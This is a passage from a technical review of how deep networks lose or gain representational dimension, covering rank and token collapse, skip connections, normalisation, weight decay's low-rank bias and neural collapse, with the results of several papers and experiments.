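The vectors acquire a large common mean, and their differences shrink relative to it but stay equally spread. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves that the cosine between two inputs' vectors approaches 1 as 1 − 9π²/(2l²) after l layers, whatever the starting angle. All pairs of inputs therefore end up about equally far apart. In an infinitely wide network, the centred participation ratio would then rise towards its maximum while the uncentred one falls to 1.

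Real layers have finite width, and Jakub and Nica show that the resulting random fluctuations multiply the angle by a further factor of about exp(−1/n) at each layer of width n. Over 30 layers, these factors multiply to 0.89 at width 256 and 0.39 at width 32. The angle therefore shrinks exponentially with depth rather than as 1/l. The fluctuations also distort the cloud, so the constant 99 in the table holds only if the layers are much wider than the network is deep.

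A random network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU can make its inputs more or less alike, depending on the variance of its weights. *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) describes two phases: small weights make any two inputs converge, while large weights make them separate, however similar they are. The boundary lies where the product of the weight variance, the width and the function's mean squared slope equals 1. For the ReLU, whose slope is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, this gives a weight variance of 2 divided by the width, which *Dropout Universality* (2026) identifies with the standard He initialisation. A ReLU network without bias terms has no phase in which inputs separate, because larger weights lengthen all its vectors by the same factor and leave the angles between them unchanged.

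### Attention averages the tokens

An attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by a matrix of value weights. Two other matrices, the query and key weights, determine how much each token counts in the average. Repeated averaging makes tokens alike, and attention does this unusually fast.

Transformers normally add each step's output to its input, as ResNets do. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied attention layers without these skip connections and without feed-forward steps. Let R be what remains of the token matrix after subtracting the closest matrix whose rows are all identical. For L layers with one head each, they prove that, in a suitable norm,

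‖R_L‖ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖R₀‖^(3ᴸ)

where β bounds the size of the weight matrices and d is the length of the query and key vectors. If 4β/√d is 1 and the tokens start with a residual of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the convergence is "doubly exponential".

The cube appears because attention weights depend on products of two token vectors, each of which is a common part plus a residual. The terms that involve the common part either cancel or affect all tokens' averages equally, so one token's weights differ from another's only through the product of two residuals, which is of order R². These weights then multiply the residuals themselves, so the outputs differ only by order R³. As the tokens become more alike, their averages do too, which speeds up the collapse.

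The bound guarantees collapse only when the initial residual is small enough, given the size of the weights. To see what happens in practice, Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet and ran them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens collapsed rapidly in all three models, before and after training. In theory, feed-forward steps can slow the collapse by stretching small differences, but they had no visible effect in these experiments. Dong and colleagues caution that without skip connections, a trained feed-forward step receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

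They also argue that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, has no effect on the collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) reviews later work showing that layer normalisation can slow the collapse when each token attends to only some of the others. Longer texts make the problem worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces this to a gap between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues of the random attention matrix, which causes tokens to align within a single layer as the text grows longer. It proposes removing the direction of the largest eigenvalue from every attention matrix.

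### Skip connections only slow the alignment of tokens

Dong and colleagues prove only that networks with skip connections can avoid collapse for some weights, such as value weights of zero. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) analyse these networks with random weights. They assume uniform attention, which random weights approximate, and leave out the ReLU. Attention then adds the same vector to every token, and the expected squared length of this vector equals that of the mean token. Each layer therefore doubles the squared length of the mean relative to the differences between tokens.

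For n perpendicular tokens of equal length, their formulas give an average correlation after L layers of

ρ = (2ᴸ − 1) / (2ᴸ + n − 1)

With 128 tokens, the correlation ρ between tokens is 0.33 after six layers and 0.97 after twelve. It stays near 0.01 at any depth if the output of every attention and feed-forward step is multiplied by 1/√L before being added. This scaling replaces 2ᴸ with (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds e. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) recommends the same kind of scaling and finds that dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, also keeps the tokens from becoming alike.

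Alignment affects learning because it shrinks the gradient that training uses to update the query and key weights, which determine where each token attends. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing where a token attends doesn't change the output. Noci and colleagues prove that the gradient on the query and key weights is then exactly zero. For Gaussian tokens with correlation ρ, the squared size of this gradient is proportional to (1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.97 it is about a thousandth of its value for uncorrelated tokens. The gradient on the value weights instead grows with ρ.

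They tested the scaling by training a translation model with plain gradient descent. This normally works less well on transformers than Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Scaling the branches and dropping layer normalisation raised the translation score (BLEU) from 31.4 to 32.8. Sharpening the attention weights as well, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7, slightly above Adam's 35.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger gradients rather than the scaling that keeps tokens apart.

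### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation divides each unit's activations by their root mean square over a batch of inputs, usually after subtracting their mean. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that this keeps the representations of different inputs from collapsing in a linear network with random weights.

The proof starts from the participation ratio of the uncentred representations. After normalisation every unit has mean square 1, so in a layer of width d the ratio is

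PR = d² / (d + sum of the squared correlations between different units)

The ratio can be small only if the units are strongly correlated. If the representations collapsed to one direction, every pair of units would have a correlation of +1 or −1. With small enough updates at each layer, each correlation would keep its sign at every later layer. But the random weights are symmetric around zero, so the correlation between two units must average zero over many layers. This contradicts the fixed sign, so the rank is at least 2.

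A longer argument raises the bound to the order of √d. For a width of 256, that is about 16 directions, multiplied by an unknown constant. The argument requires full-rank inputs, a weak contribution from each layer and some technical conditions. In simulations with widths from 8 to 256 and a million layers, the √d growth also appeared without skip connections. Without normalisation, linear networks collapse to rank one even with skip connections, unless each layer's contribution is made smaller in deeper networks.

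### Skip connections and the Jacobian

Skip connections are more effective at protecting the Jacobian. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied networks of feed-forward blocks with random weights. Each block adds a branch f, scaled by β, to its input:

h_l = h_(l−1) + β·f(h_(l−1))

The Jacobian of a block is I + βJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the branch. The matrix multiplications and activations inside the branch reduce the effective rank, while the identity passes every direction unchanged. When Everett placed a skip connection around every fourth block instead of every block, the effective rank fell within each group of four and rose again at the skip.

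How much rank survives depends on the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the size of the branch Jacobian relative to the identity. For ReLU branches this ratio is √(1/2)·β·αᴹ, where α is the scale of the initial weights and M is the number of weight matrices in the branch. In random networks the branches point in unrelated directions, so the total contribution of L blocks grows as √L, as in a random walk. Everett found that the effective rank depends on the weights' scale and the depth only through β·αᴹ·√L, and begins to fall when this product reaches about 1. Setting β to 1/√L keeps the product the same at any depth. Noci and colleagues derived the same scaling for token collapse, which has a different mechanism.

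The placement of layer normalisation changes the ratio too. The original transformer normalises the running total after each addition, a design called Post-Norm. Most current language models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the copy that enters the branch.

| | Post-Norm | Pre-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Returns to the same length after every block | Grows as √l |
| Branch-to-skip ratio | Constant | Falls as 1/√l |
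| Accumulated branches relative to the skip after 384 blocks | 14 times | 2.4 times |
| Effective rank of the Jacobian | Collapses | Levels off |

The rank collapse does not appear to come from the normalisation itself, although rescaling a vector to a fixed length removes one direction from the Jacobian. Everett blocked the gradient through the length, so that the step rescaled the vector without removing a direction, and the rank collapsed just as before. The missing directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

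### The second matrix and the wider hidden layer

A transformer's feed-forward branch has one weight matrix before the activation and another after it. Without the second matrix, the branch adds the ReLU's outputs directly to the running total. These outputs are never negative, so every block's mean output has a component in the direction where all coordinates are equal. Everett measured an average cosine of 0.32 between the mean outputs of different blocks, which matches the 1/π expected between the ReLU outputs for two perpendicular inputs. The sum of these means grows in proportion to depth, while the rest of the representation grows only as the square root of depth. A second random matrix rotates each block's mean in a different direction, so the means mostly cancel.

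In a 512-block Pre-Norm network with one matrix per block, a single direction held essentially all of the squared length of the uncentred representations. With two matrices per block, one direction held 70%, the remaining 30% was spread over hundreds of directions, and the effective rank stayed near half the width.

The collapse with a single matrix did little harm, however. On CIFAR-10, Pre-Norm networks with one matrix per branch came within a percentage point of those with two at every depth up to 1,000, although their representations had an effective rank of about 2 before training. Effective rank was measured without centring and mostly reflects the common mean, so the low value makes the result look more surprising than it is. CIFAR-10 is also an easy task, as Everett notes, and a harder one might show a difference.

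The hidden layer of the branch is usually four times as wide as its input. For any given input, the ReLU switches off about half of the hidden units, and the extra width keeps this from reducing the rank of the branch's own Jacobian. If the input has width d and the hidden layer has width m, about m/2 units remain active, so they can transmit all d directions only if m is at least 2d. At exactly 2d the Jacobian has full rank, but it shrinks some directions severely.

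Random matrix theory gives the range of the squared singular values of the active part of the first matrix. Scaled to average 1, they lie between (1 − 1/√γ)² and (1 + 1/√γ)², where γ = m/(2d). When the hidden width m is twice the input width d, they range from 0 to 4, and when it is four times d, from 0.09 to 2.9. The fourfold expansion therefore leaves a safe margin above zero, but requires more parameters.

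### An ensemble of shallow networks

Passing most of the signal around the branches makes the network effectively shallower. Multiplying out the blocks' Jacobians gives one term for each route through the network, where a route either enters or skips each branch. If the random branches are independent, routes enter L·r²/(1 + r²) branches on average, weighted by their contribution to the squared size of the Jacobian, where L is the number of blocks and r is the branch-to-skip ratio. With 48 blocks and r² = 1/2, this is 16 branches. Setting β = 1/√48 reduces it to about 0.5.

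In the second case the network behaves more like a sum of many shallow networks than like 48 successive steps. Pre-Norm has a milder form of the same effect, because its later blocks change the running total less and less. Everett connects this to evidence that removing a single deep layer from a trained language model often causes little loss of performance.

Dong and colleagues found a similar dependence on short routes in small trained transformers with only six layers. They trained models to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then computed predictions from routes of one length at a time. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. The test probably understates how much the long routes contribute, because a route that is useless alone may still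 correct the output of the others.

Batch normalisation does not require this trade, since in the simulations it preserved rank without skip connections. How much the trade hurts performance depends on the task. Everett cites language models that improved with depth at the rate expected of an ensemble, but also synthetic multi-step reasoning tasks on which deeper transformers beat shallower, wider ones that were at least as large.

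### Whether collapse harms training

Several experiments link collapse before training to poor learning. In Everett's Pre-Norm networks, the Jacobian's effective rank stayed above 20% of the width, and every configuration learned CIFAR-10. In deep Post-Norm networks with large initial weights, it fell to 1–2% of the width, and accuracy dropped towards chance level, 10%. Jakub and Nica trained 45 fully connected architectures on three image sets and found lower test accuracy where their formula predicted a smaller angle between inputs before training. They trained for only one epoch, so part of the difference may be in how fast the networks learn rather than in their final accuracy.

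Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, followed 4,084 small networks during training on 32 examples of a linear function. In 1,106 of them, some layer was close to rank one and stayed there, usually from the first measurement on. Only 0.9% of these runs reached a low training loss, compared with 83% of the 187 runs in which the rank dropped and then recovered. Skip connections raised the odds of success about fivefold, adjusting for other settings. Some failures were unavoidable, because a linear network with a rank-one layer cannot produce a target of higher rank. Low rank short of full collapse was not clearly harmful. Of the runs that stayed in this state, 41% succeeded, compared with 35% of those whose rank remained high.

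To test whether rank affects training or only correlates with it, Daneshmand and colleagues changed the rank before training. They raised it in unnormalised networks with a short preliminary optimisation that used no labels. Very deep fully connected networks then trained faster than ones with batch normalisation. They also lowered the rank in batch-normalised networks by using initial weights with the usual variance but no negative values. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 could then no longer fit CIFAR-10. This second result is less conclusive because removing negative weights changes more than the rank.

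They also explain how collapse can stop learning even when gradients are large. For each example, the gradient on an output unit's weights is the unit's error multiplied by the last hidden vector. If the hidden vectors of all inputs lie on one line, all these gradients lie on it too, so the examples can change the weights only along that line.

### Repairing a collapsed network

Preventing collapse is easier than repairing it. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained small language models with 12 or 24 blocks, then weakened their skip connections from full strength to 2%. The stable rank of the token representations in the last block, measured after centring, fell below 1.5. The loss rose to about 7.6 nats, close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequencies. Another 4,000 training steps did not restore the rank.

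The researchers then trained copies of each collapsed network further, with an extra loss term that rewarded a higher token rank. One version's gradient faded as the rank approached one, while the other's stayed the same size. Neither version restored the rank in any network, even though the constant term's gradient was about 9% as large as the main task's. A common alternative based on the cosine between tokens also failed to restore it.

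Measurements in each block showed why. In 17 of 18 networks, the task gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. This matches Noci and colleagues' prediction for random weights. The extra term's gradient was strong in the first blocks but faded towards the last ones, so any differences it created between tokens disappeared before the output.

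Gradually restoring the skip connections to full strength brought back the rank in all 18 networks. Restoring them all at once raised the query and key gradients at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed. Restoring them only to the strength at which collapse had begun, about 2–3%, was not enough. At 10%, only 7 of 18 networks recovered, although none had collapsed at that strength while the connections were being weakened. Waiting before restoring the connections also slowed recovery or prevented it.

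These experiments show that the extra terms fail while the skip connections stay weak, but such terms could still help in other conditions. The networks were small, with at most 11 million parameters, and the result was different when the rank fell for another reason. Hofmann and Mäder lowered the rank of eight new networks by training them for 200 steps at 16 times the normal learning rate. Gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered without treatment once the rate returned to normal. At 32 times the normal rate, none recovered within the same period, although their rank was rising.

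Performance did not fully recover when the rank did. The loss remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks at the same step after the skip connections were restored, and 0.86 to 1.04 nats above it after the bursts of high learning rate. Some of this gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse.

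## How training compresses the later layers

Ansuini and colleagues and Recanatesi and colleagues found that training lowers nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension near the output of image classifiers. Random weights can also compress representations, but they do not explain this effect of training. Three aspects of training tend to lower the estimates: noise in the weight updates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and class labels, which a network can predict without keeping images of the same class apart.

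### Noise in the weight updates

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, computes each update from a small random batch of examples. The update therefore differs from the one the full training set would give, and the difference acts as noise. Recanatesi and colleagues modelled this noise in a network with one hidden layer by adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each readout weight (a weight connecting the hidden layer to an output).

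Let h be the hidden vector for one example and eᵢ the error of output i without noise. Noise σξᵢ on that output's weights changes the output by σξᵢ·h, so the squared error averages to

⟨(eᵢ − σξᵢ·h)²⟩ = eᵢ² + σ²‖h‖²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Summing over c outputs and all examples gives

average loss = loss without noise + cσ² Σ‖h‖²

Recanatesi and colleagues leave out the factor c, which only rescales σ². On average, then, noise on the readout weights has the same effect as a penalty on the squared length of the hidden vectors.

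This penalty removes directions that the readout ignores. Suppose the readout multiplies hidden activity along some direction by s, and the target requires an output of t. The best activity a minimises (t − sa)² + cσ²a², which gives

a = st / (s² + cσ²)

If s is zero, any activity fits the target equally well without noise, but with noise the best value is zero. Activity also shrinks in directions that the readout uses only weakly. With cσ² = 0.01 and t = 1, noise lowers the best activity from 1 to 0.99 where s is 1, but from 20 to 4 where s is 0.05. The hidden vectors therefore end up within the directions that the readout uses, and there are no more of these than there are outputs. The result is weaker with a ReLU, because its outputs cannot be negative and so a layer may need some activity in unread directions.

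Recanatesi and colleagues tested whether this extends to deeper networks by training a seven-layer network with 200 units per layer on Fashion-MNIST. When they added noise to the weights during training, the estimated dimension of the classes fell more steeply with depth. They also report that smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, led to stronger compression.

The derivation has a gap, however, because the penalty acts on the size of the hidden vectors and not directly on their dimension. Doubling the readout weights and halving every hidden vector cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the outputs or the dimension. Weight decay limits this rescaling by penalising large readout weights. When both the readout weights and the hidden vectors are penalised, the smallest total penalty for a given set of outputs is proportional to the sum of the singular values of the output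 matrix, which does favour fewer directions.

Later work from the same group keeps size and dimension apart. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, start from the finding that noisy training often reaches flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The first layer multiplies its weights W by the input x, so a network that is insensitive to changes in W must also be fairly insensitive to changes in x:

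‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

They prove from relations of this kind that flatness limits how far a small change in the input can move the output and how much volume a small region of inputs can keep. They do not expect local dimension to follow flatness in the same way. A network that shrinks a region tenfold in every direction greatly reduces the region's volume but not its dimension.

### Weight decay in deep linear networks

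Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. In a single linear layer, this penalty shrinks the weights without favouring a low rank, but in a stack of layers it also favours a low rank. This effect has an exact formula when the stacked layers are linear.

Suppose L linear layers together compute a matrix A with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Writing ‖W_l‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W_l, the smallest possible total is

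min Σ‖W_l‖² = L · Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

One can reach this value by giving every layer the L-th root of each singular value and aligning the layers so that these roots multiply back to A. Each layer then contributes Σ sᵢ^(2/L). Two inequalities show that no other choice costs less. Hölder's inequality for singular values gives

Σ sᵢ^(2/L) ≤ (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖)^(2/L)

The right side is the geometric mean of the squared norms ‖W_l‖², which cannot exceed their ordinary average. Multiplying by L gives the formula.

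The table compares a matrix with two equal singular values to one with a single larger value. The squared singular values sum to 2 in both cases.

| Layers | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (1.41, 0) | Second cost relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.7 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 100 | 50.7 | 0.51 |

With many layers, the weight penalty depends almost entirely on how many singular values of A are above zero and hardly at all on their size. As the number of layers L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for any positive singular value s but stays at 0 if s is 0, so the penalty divided by L approaches the rank of A. The loss also includes the fit to the data, so a direction that the task needs can remain if removing it would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty.

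### Weight decay in nonlinear networks

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extends this result to fully connected networks with ReLUs and similar activation functions. Let R(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers can compute the function f. A nonlinear function has no single obvious rank, so Jacot uses two:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the matrix of derivatives of f has at any input.
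- The bottleneck rank is the smallest number k such that f can pass through k numbers in the middle, as one piecewise linear function into k dimensions followed by another out of them.

Jacot proves that, in the limit of infinite depth, R(f)/L lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers reduce the input to k numbers, where k is the bottleneck rank, and whose last few layers compute the output from them. The layers in between copy the k numbers unchanged. Copying takes k weights equal to 1 per layer, so in a very deep network the sum of squared weights is close to kL. The lower bound comes from applying the linear argument to the derivatives of f at a single input, where a ReLU only multiplies each coordinate by 0 or 1.

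The two ranks agree for many functions but can differ. One of Jacot's examples maps the plane onto the shape of an X. Almost everywhere, the output can move only along a line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But no continuous function can flatten the X onto a line in a way that another continuous function can reverse, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectures that the limiting cost always equals the bottleneck rank.

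A nonlinear network can compress its representations too much. It can fit any finite training set with a bottleneck of one number, by placing each input at a different point on a line and then mapping each point to the right output. At extreme depth, the optimal solution is therefore close to rank one, even if the true function has a higher rank. In at least one layer of a network with L layers, the ratio of the second singular value of the representations to the first is at most of order L^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many layers.

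The rank-one solution needs larger weights as the amount of data grows. If the correct outputs fill a k-dimensional region, a one-dimensional path through N of them has a length of the order N^(1−1/k), and a function that traces this path needs steep slopes and therefore large weights. Jacot argues that, for a given amount of data, there is a range of depths where the solution with the smallest weights has the true rank. In a test with a rank-4 function from 50 inputs to 50 outputs, a 13-layer network trained on 500 examples had representations of approximately rank 4 in its middle layers. The activation function had almost no effect in those layers, as expected if they mostly copy their input. Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution below the true rank, even in very deep networks.

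The dimension is lowest in the middle layers here, because extra layers add least to the weight decay penalty where they have the fewest dimensions to copy. Weight decay alone therefore doesn't predict that the dimension falls steadily up to the last hidden layer. If the output needs more directions than the bottleneck provides, the rank has to rise again before the end.

Skip connections change the calculation because they copy a representation without using weights. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) still obtains the same upper and lower bounds for infinitely deep ResNets in the limit of very weak regularisation. In these networks, the weight penalty comes mainly from scaling up the k numbers by a large factor rather than from copying them.

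### Neural collapse

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It develops when training continues long after a classifier has learned to label every training image correctly. Four properties of the last hidden layer emerge together:

- The representations of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common average, become equally long and equally far apart.
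- The classifier's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
- The classifier then chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. For K classes, they form a regular simplex, which spans K − 1 dimensions, so the layer must be at least that wide.

Under perfect collapse, every variance-based measure returns K − 1 if the classes are equally large. When the centred means have length 1, they sum to zero and the dot product of any two is −1/(K − 1). The matrix of these dot products has one eigenvalue of zero and K − 1 eigenvalues equal to K/(K − 1). With equally large classes, the covariance matrix of the pooled representations therefore has K − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues.

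| Measure | One class | All K classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, centred | No variance left (0/0) | K − 1 |
| Effective rank, exponential of matrix entropy and stable rank, centred | No variance left (0/0) | K − 1 |
| Rank, centred | 0 | K − 1 |
| All of these, not centred, if the class means are perpendicular | 1 | K |
| True dimension | 0 | 0 |

For ten classes, the pooled participation ratio is 9, which is low for a layer with hundreds of units. With many more classes, the ratio can rise as a network collapses.

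Neighbour-based estimates, by contrast, can still give a dimension of 10 or 20 for a class that has almost completely collapsed. TwoNN ignores overall scale, so shrinking a class to a millionth of its size leaves its estimate unchanged. The estimate describes the shape of the remaining scatter and becomes undefined only when the points coincide.

For the pooled cloud, the TwoNN estimate depends on the number of examples per class. With one example per class, all distances are equal, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is infinite. With two examples, the nearest neighbour is from the same class and the second nearest is from another, so the ratio grows without limit and the estimate falls towards zero. With three or more examples, both neighbours come from the same class and the estimate again describes the scatter within classes. Ansuini and colleagues' pooled ImageNet sample had about two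 images per category on average, so even partial collapse could have lowered their estimates.

### How far back collapse reaches

Real networks only approach this state. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest representations usually vary less within classes than those in intermediate layers, but do not collapse exactly.

Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of collapse in most hidden layers across a variety of architectures and datasets, usually stronger in later layers. Variation within classes fell almost entirely in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. The networks needed only their shallower layers for simple datasets but used all their layers for harder ones.

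Extra depth seems to add collapsed layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trained fully connected and convolutional networks of varying depth on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In networks deeper than some threshold, assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean representation gave nearly perfect results in all of the top layers.

Later layers also collapse earlier in training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports an experiment that trained a network with three hidden layers for 80,000 updates on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, followed by the layer before it. This was a single preliminary experiment, and it did not show whether earlier layers would collapse completely with more training.

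*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) shows that collapse in one layer also limits the rank of the weights in later layers. When training with weight decay has converged, the weight decay term for each weight matrix exactly balances the gradient of the unpenalised loss, so the matrix is proportional to that gradient. Each example contributes a gradient of rank at most 1. If an earlier layer maps all the examples to K points, one for each class, the gradients from each class are all multiples of a single matrix, so the total gradient and the weight matrix have rank at most K.

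When collapse is partial, the distance between the weight matrix and the nearest matrix of rank K is at most a constant times the remaining variation, divided by the strength of weight decay. Zangrando and colleagues checked this with a four-layer network on artificial data containing ten clusters. The weight matrices came closer to rank 10 as the clusters tightened or weight decay grew stronger.

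### Collapse in every layer can cost too much

That point comes when weight decay favours fewer than K directions. In deep neural collapse, several successive layers all have the properties of neural collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, asked whether this structure minimises a loss made up of squared error plus weight decay. They used the deep unconstrained features model, which covers the last L layers of a ReLU network and treats the vectors entering them as free variables, on the assumption that the earlier layers can produce any vectors.

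For most combinations of depth and number of classes, deep neural collapse is not optimal. The proof constructs a solution with lower loss. With ten classes, for example, it assigns each class to a different one of the ten possible pairs of five points. In the intermediate layers, a class's vector has two nonzero coordinates, one for each point in its pair. The ten class vectors therefore span five dimensions, whereas deep neural collapse without bias terms uses ten. After centring, the five-point solution has a participation ratio of 4, compared with 9 for perfect collapse.

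One more layer recovers the ten separate classes. It has one unit per class, with a weight of −1 for the two points in that class's pair and +1 for the other three. The unit's input is proportional to −2 for its own class, 0 for classes that share one point with it and +2 for classes that share none. The ReLU keeps only the positive values, which raises the rank from five to ten, so the readout can produce the correct labels.

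Súkeník and colleagues proved that this type of solution has a lower loss than deep neural collapse for at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. In experiments, they also found better solutions than collapse with only three classes and four layers, or seven classes and three layers. With two classes or two layers, earlier proofs show that deep neural collapse is optimal.

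The dispute is about how the class means are arranged. The first property of neural collapse, that each class converges to its mean, still holds in this model. Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution has this property in the last hidden layer, and none of their experiments converged to a solution without it. Zangrando and colleagues proved that the property is optimal in all intermediate layers too, but their theorem applies only to solutions of rank K or higher, so it doesn't conflict with the five-point solution.

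Training does find such low-rank solutions. With ten classes and free input vectors, the intermediate layers reached ranks of 5 to 8. Súkeník and colleagues then attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the whole network with ordinary but strong weight decay. In the third of these layers, the class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. The effective ranks of the five layers on CIFAR-10 were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, lowest in the middle layer, as in Jacot's account.

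### Why collapse still appears

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) examines the same question with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and mostly with linear layers. Deep neural collapse is again not optimal when there are at least four classes and three layers, or six classes and two layers. Cross-entropy allows especially low ranks because the correct class only has to have the highest score. If the K class means lie at different points on a circle, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so two directions are enough for any number of classes.

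They offer two reasons why gradient descent still often ends in collapse. First, when weight decay is weak, training can settle at some collapsed solutions because, to second order, no small change in the weights lowers the loss there. Second, collapsed solutions become more common relative to lower-rank ones as layers get wider, because a solution with more directions can be built from the weights in more ways. As width grows, the dimension of the set of weights that give a collapsed solution approaches (K − 1)/r times that of the set for a solution of rank r, or 1.8 times for ten classes and rank 5. In their experiments, a larger share of runs ended in collapse as width increased. They acknowledge that the second argument is heuristic, since a larger set of solutions need not attract more training runs.

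Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* that the bias towards low rank does not require weight decay. Without weight decay, enlarging the weights can always reduce cross-entropy further, so training never reaches a minimum. The long-run outcome depends on how large a margin a solution achieves for a given weight norm. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score.

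When matrices are multiplied, their product shrinks less if the solution uses fewer directions. Suppose the matrix of free input vectors and each of the L weight matrices have norm 1 and r equal singular values of 1/√r. Their product then has norm r^(−L/2). With L = 4, this is 0.012 for nine directions and 0.25 for two, which is about 20 times larger. But using two directions also makes the angles between neighbouring classes much smaller, so the margin depends on both the norm and the angles. The table shows the margin for ten classes, relative to that of neural collapse. In the middle column, the classes form five pairs of opposite vectors in five perpendicular directions.

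| Weight matrices L | Five pairs, 5 directions | Circle, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 13 | 150 |

Neural collapse has the largest margin of the three only when L is 1. Garrod and colleagues prove that, as depth goes to infinity, the circle is the best arrangement within a broad class of symmetric solutions.

Depth also affects how the singular values of the output matrix grow during training. In this model, when the weights are small, each singular value a grows at a rate of about a^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 1, the exponent is 1, so all singular values grow by the same proportion, and a smaller correction term draws them together. With L = 3, the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast relative to its size. Early differences therefore widen, and some directions may never catch up.

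Width works against this. Garrod and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with small random weights, the first updates push the outputs towards the regular simplex. The singular values therefore start out nearly equal, leaving little difference for depth to amplify. To test both effects, they trained ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a varying number of fully connected ReLU layers at the end. With one such layer, the effective rank of the mean outputs was close to 9, as neural collapse predicts. The rank fell as they added layers, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose with width.

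### Skip connections favour collapse

The low-rank solutions all arise in plain stacks of layers. For networks with skip connections and layer normalisation, by contrast, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that every optimal solution is close to neural collapse in the last hidden layer. The deeper the network, the closer the solutions are to collapse. The theorem covers the whole network and uses real inputs instead of treating the input vectors as free variables.

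A rough calculation shows why the architecture matters. In a plain stack, every layer needs weights for each direction it passes on, so an extra direction adds more to the sum of squared weights in a deeper network. In a residual network, the skip connections pass on all directions, and the layers need weights only to change them. Suppose L blocks with one weight matrix each share a total change of size D. Each block needs weights of size about D/L, and their squares add up to about D²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. That leaves only the final classifier's weights, which, for hidden vectors of fixed length, are smallest when the vectors form a regular simplex.

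Blocks with two weight matrices are less favourable. The change a block makes is proportional to the product of its two matrices, so each matrix needs a size of about √(D/L). Summed over all blocks, the squared sizes come to about 2D at any depth. This fits the theorem's extra condition for such blocks, that weight decay must approach zero as depth grows.

Training does not necessarily find an optimal solution, but Súkeník and colleagues also report that collapse became more pronounced with depth in their experiments on ResNets and vision transformers. Garrod and colleagues point out that most of the networks in which Papyan, Han and Donoho first saw neural collapse had skip connections. VGG, which has none, showed the least collapse. These networks also differ in other ways, so training the same network with and without skip connections would be a better test.

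## Theoretical reasons for low and for high dimension

Training lowers the estimated dimension near the output of many classifiers, but this does not necessarily help the classifier. In theory, low dimension can help because it puts new inputs closer to training examples, and high dimension can help because it gives a linear classifier more ways to divide the points. These arguments mostly concern different kinds of dimension, and each depends on conditions that cannot be checked by measuring dimension.

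### Gaps between training examples

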